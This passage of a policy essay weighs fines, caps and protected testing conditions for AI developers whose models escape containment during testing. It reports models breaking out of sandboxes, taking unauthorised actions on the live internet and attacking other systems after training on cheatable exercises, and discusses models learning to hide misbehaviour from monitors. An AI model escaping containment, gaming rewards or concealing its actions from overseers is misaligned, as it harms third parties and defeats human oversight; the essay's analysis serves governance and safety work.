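Fining developers for the test itself, such as running a model with its safeguards switched off, would be the worst choice, because it would punish developers that look for dangerous abilities but not those that release models without checking for them.

Weak containment is a better target for penalties because developers control it, but the law should distinguish between kinds of weakness. In Anthropic's case, the test environment had an open internet connection that nobody had checked for. OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed environment through a flaw that nobody knew about. A careful company could have had a flaw like that, and it would be unfair to fine one that had several other layers of defence in place.

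The failure to notice an incident is at least as good a target for penalties. According to a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. However, a fine that grew with every undetected day would discourage companies from searching old records, so it would be better to fine them for the lack of monitoring, regardless of what it would have found.

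Outside testing makes it harder to decide who should pay a penalty. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Fining Anthropic would give developers a reason to keep their models away from independent testers. Fining the institute would punish a public body for doing its job. It would be logical to make whoever runs the test environment responsible for containment, but that would put small testing firms in the position of the implant suppliers.

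Tests can also hurt a developer in court even when nothing escapes. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, because the record might help a claimant prove carelessness. For this reason, Ramakrishnan calls liability without advance regulation "in certain respects perverse". Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require the investigations, or that the investigations count as evidence of care.

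Testing already carries legal risk, even without early penalties. In 2024 the same three writers imagined a case in which researchers prompted a model to write a computer worm that escaped the test environment and damaged millions of machines. They thought the developer might well be liable under existing negligence law.

### Removing the small failures and keeping the large risk

A developer that pays for every small failure may prevent those failures without greatly reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose it expects to pay $10 million a year in fixed fines for escapes. A filter on outgoing traffic costs $1 million, stops 90 percent of the escapes and reduces the risk of a catastrophe by 5 percent. Retraining the model so that it stops trying to escape costs $6 million and halves both the number of escapes and the risk.

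The filter saves $9 million in fines and the retraining only $5 million, so the developer buys the filter. After that, retraining would save just $500,000. The catastrophic risk is almost as large as before, and the public sees a tenth as many warnings.

Under Weil's scheme, a developer might save money by making claims rarer without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil lists this as a way the scheme could fail, though he sees no strong reason to expect it, and the elasticities in his formula are meant to guard against it. Dividing the award by the chance of a claim would also help. If a filter made escapes a tenth as common, each award would be ten times as large, so the developer could save money only by reducing the catastrophic risk itself. A court would have to work out how rare escapes had become, which it could hardly do without the developer's records.

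This problem is different for AI than for blasting because a model may learn to hide its misbehaviour. When Anthropic added its new monitor to training exercises, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Anthropic also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, since this might teach the model to conceal what it is doing, but found that it had accidentally trained on that reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. A developer fined for every visible misbehaviour would be tempted to train the model until the misbehaviour was no longer visible.

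In an experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulated tests, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Another AI system simulated the consequences of the model's actions, so no real computer was at risk, but the model might behave differently on a real network. If the result holds, a regulator could reduce the risk of a catastrophe more by checking training exercises for such flaws than by counting escapes.

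Some catastrophes may have no small precursor. A model might give one user the missing step in making a dangerous virus, or behave well until it had the chance to do serious damage. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly for such risks. Fines for near misses would cover more events than his damages would, but they still would not cover a danger that first appeared as a disaster. Only rules that apply before release could address that kind of danger.

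### Moving the risk elsewhere

Penalties in one place may shift work to another. The implant study offers some support, because American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. That decline doesn't show that foreign companies developed the implants that American companies didn't.

When penalties drive customers away from a developer, the effect on safety depends on where they go. Suppose two developers split a market equally, and the careless one creates three times as much risk per customer. Fines lead the careful developer to halve its risk per customer and raise its prices, and a fifth of its customers switch to the careless one. The total risk is unchanged. It would fall if the careless developer faced the same fines and responded to them, so this is an argument against penalties that cover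 only some developers.

Even a law that covers everyone may affect careful developers most. Like Trout, van der Merwe and colleagues worry about developers that underestimate the danger, since the effect of liability depends on a company's own estimate of its risk. A developer that estimates a 10 percent chance of an escape treats a $100 million fine as a $10 million cost. A rival that wrongly estimates the same chance at 0.1 percent treats the fine as a $100,000 cost and goes ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore require certain precautions of every company building sufficiently powerful models, whatever its own estimate of the risk.

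Weil acknowledges that liability alone does not stop companies from moving to places with weaker rules. He says a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforced one another's court judgments would help a great deal but may not be feasible. Moving doesn't always avoid penalties, though, because the EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe wherever they are based, and few could afford to give up that market. Tests are easier to move because they have no customers, and a developer might run its riskiest ones through a subsidiary in a country with no penalties. A $1 million fine would be too small to make that worthwhile.

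### Penalties that deter less useful work

If liability required fault, a careful developer of the diagnostic system would owe nothing, even if a jury overestimated the system's danger. Developers that are unsure what counts as careful may still overspend on precautions, but a list of required precautions would reduce that uncertainty. Weil values strict liability for encouraging developers to find safer methods, and a fault requirement would remove that incentive. It would also give developers more reason not to investigate, unless the law required them to.

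A cap limits the damage from overestimates. With penalties capped at $400 million, the tenfold overestimate in the first table would not have ended a $500 million project. The same cap would have allowed the project whose true expected harm was $1 billion, so a general cap makes sense only if lawmakers think overestimates are more likely than underestimates. A cap for outside testers has fewer drawbacks, since the developer could remain responsible for harm above it. Similar protection to Congress's exemption for implant suppliers could cover testers that follow agreed isolation rules and have no part in building the model.

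Court orders don't depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An order to isolate a test properly costs the developer the same $2 million whether the judge puts that chance at 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Because the order comes only after an escape, it does little to prevent the first one. An order can also deter useful work more than any fine. The order that the four nonprofits want against five developers would end useful projects along with dangerous ones.

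Protected testing conditions would most directly address the fear that penalties would reduce testing. A developer that met the conditions would compensate anyone its agents harmed but would pay no fine for the agents' escape. The rules Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow are close to a first draft of such conditions. They say that the test environment should have no internet access by default, and that testers should check this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, confirm that each task can be solved, tell the model which targets are off limits, and monitor it continuously so that they can stop a run that goes wrong.

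Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this kind of protection reduces the incentive to do more than the conditions require, and could freeze safety practice while people still understand little about AI safety. Regularly revising the conditions and keeping developers liable for actual harm would help.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have qualified for protection in 2026, because OpenAI set impossible tasks and left its monitoring unused, and Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection. The UK institute's test is harder to judge, because Anthropic's rules can allow internet access if testers can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its assignment.
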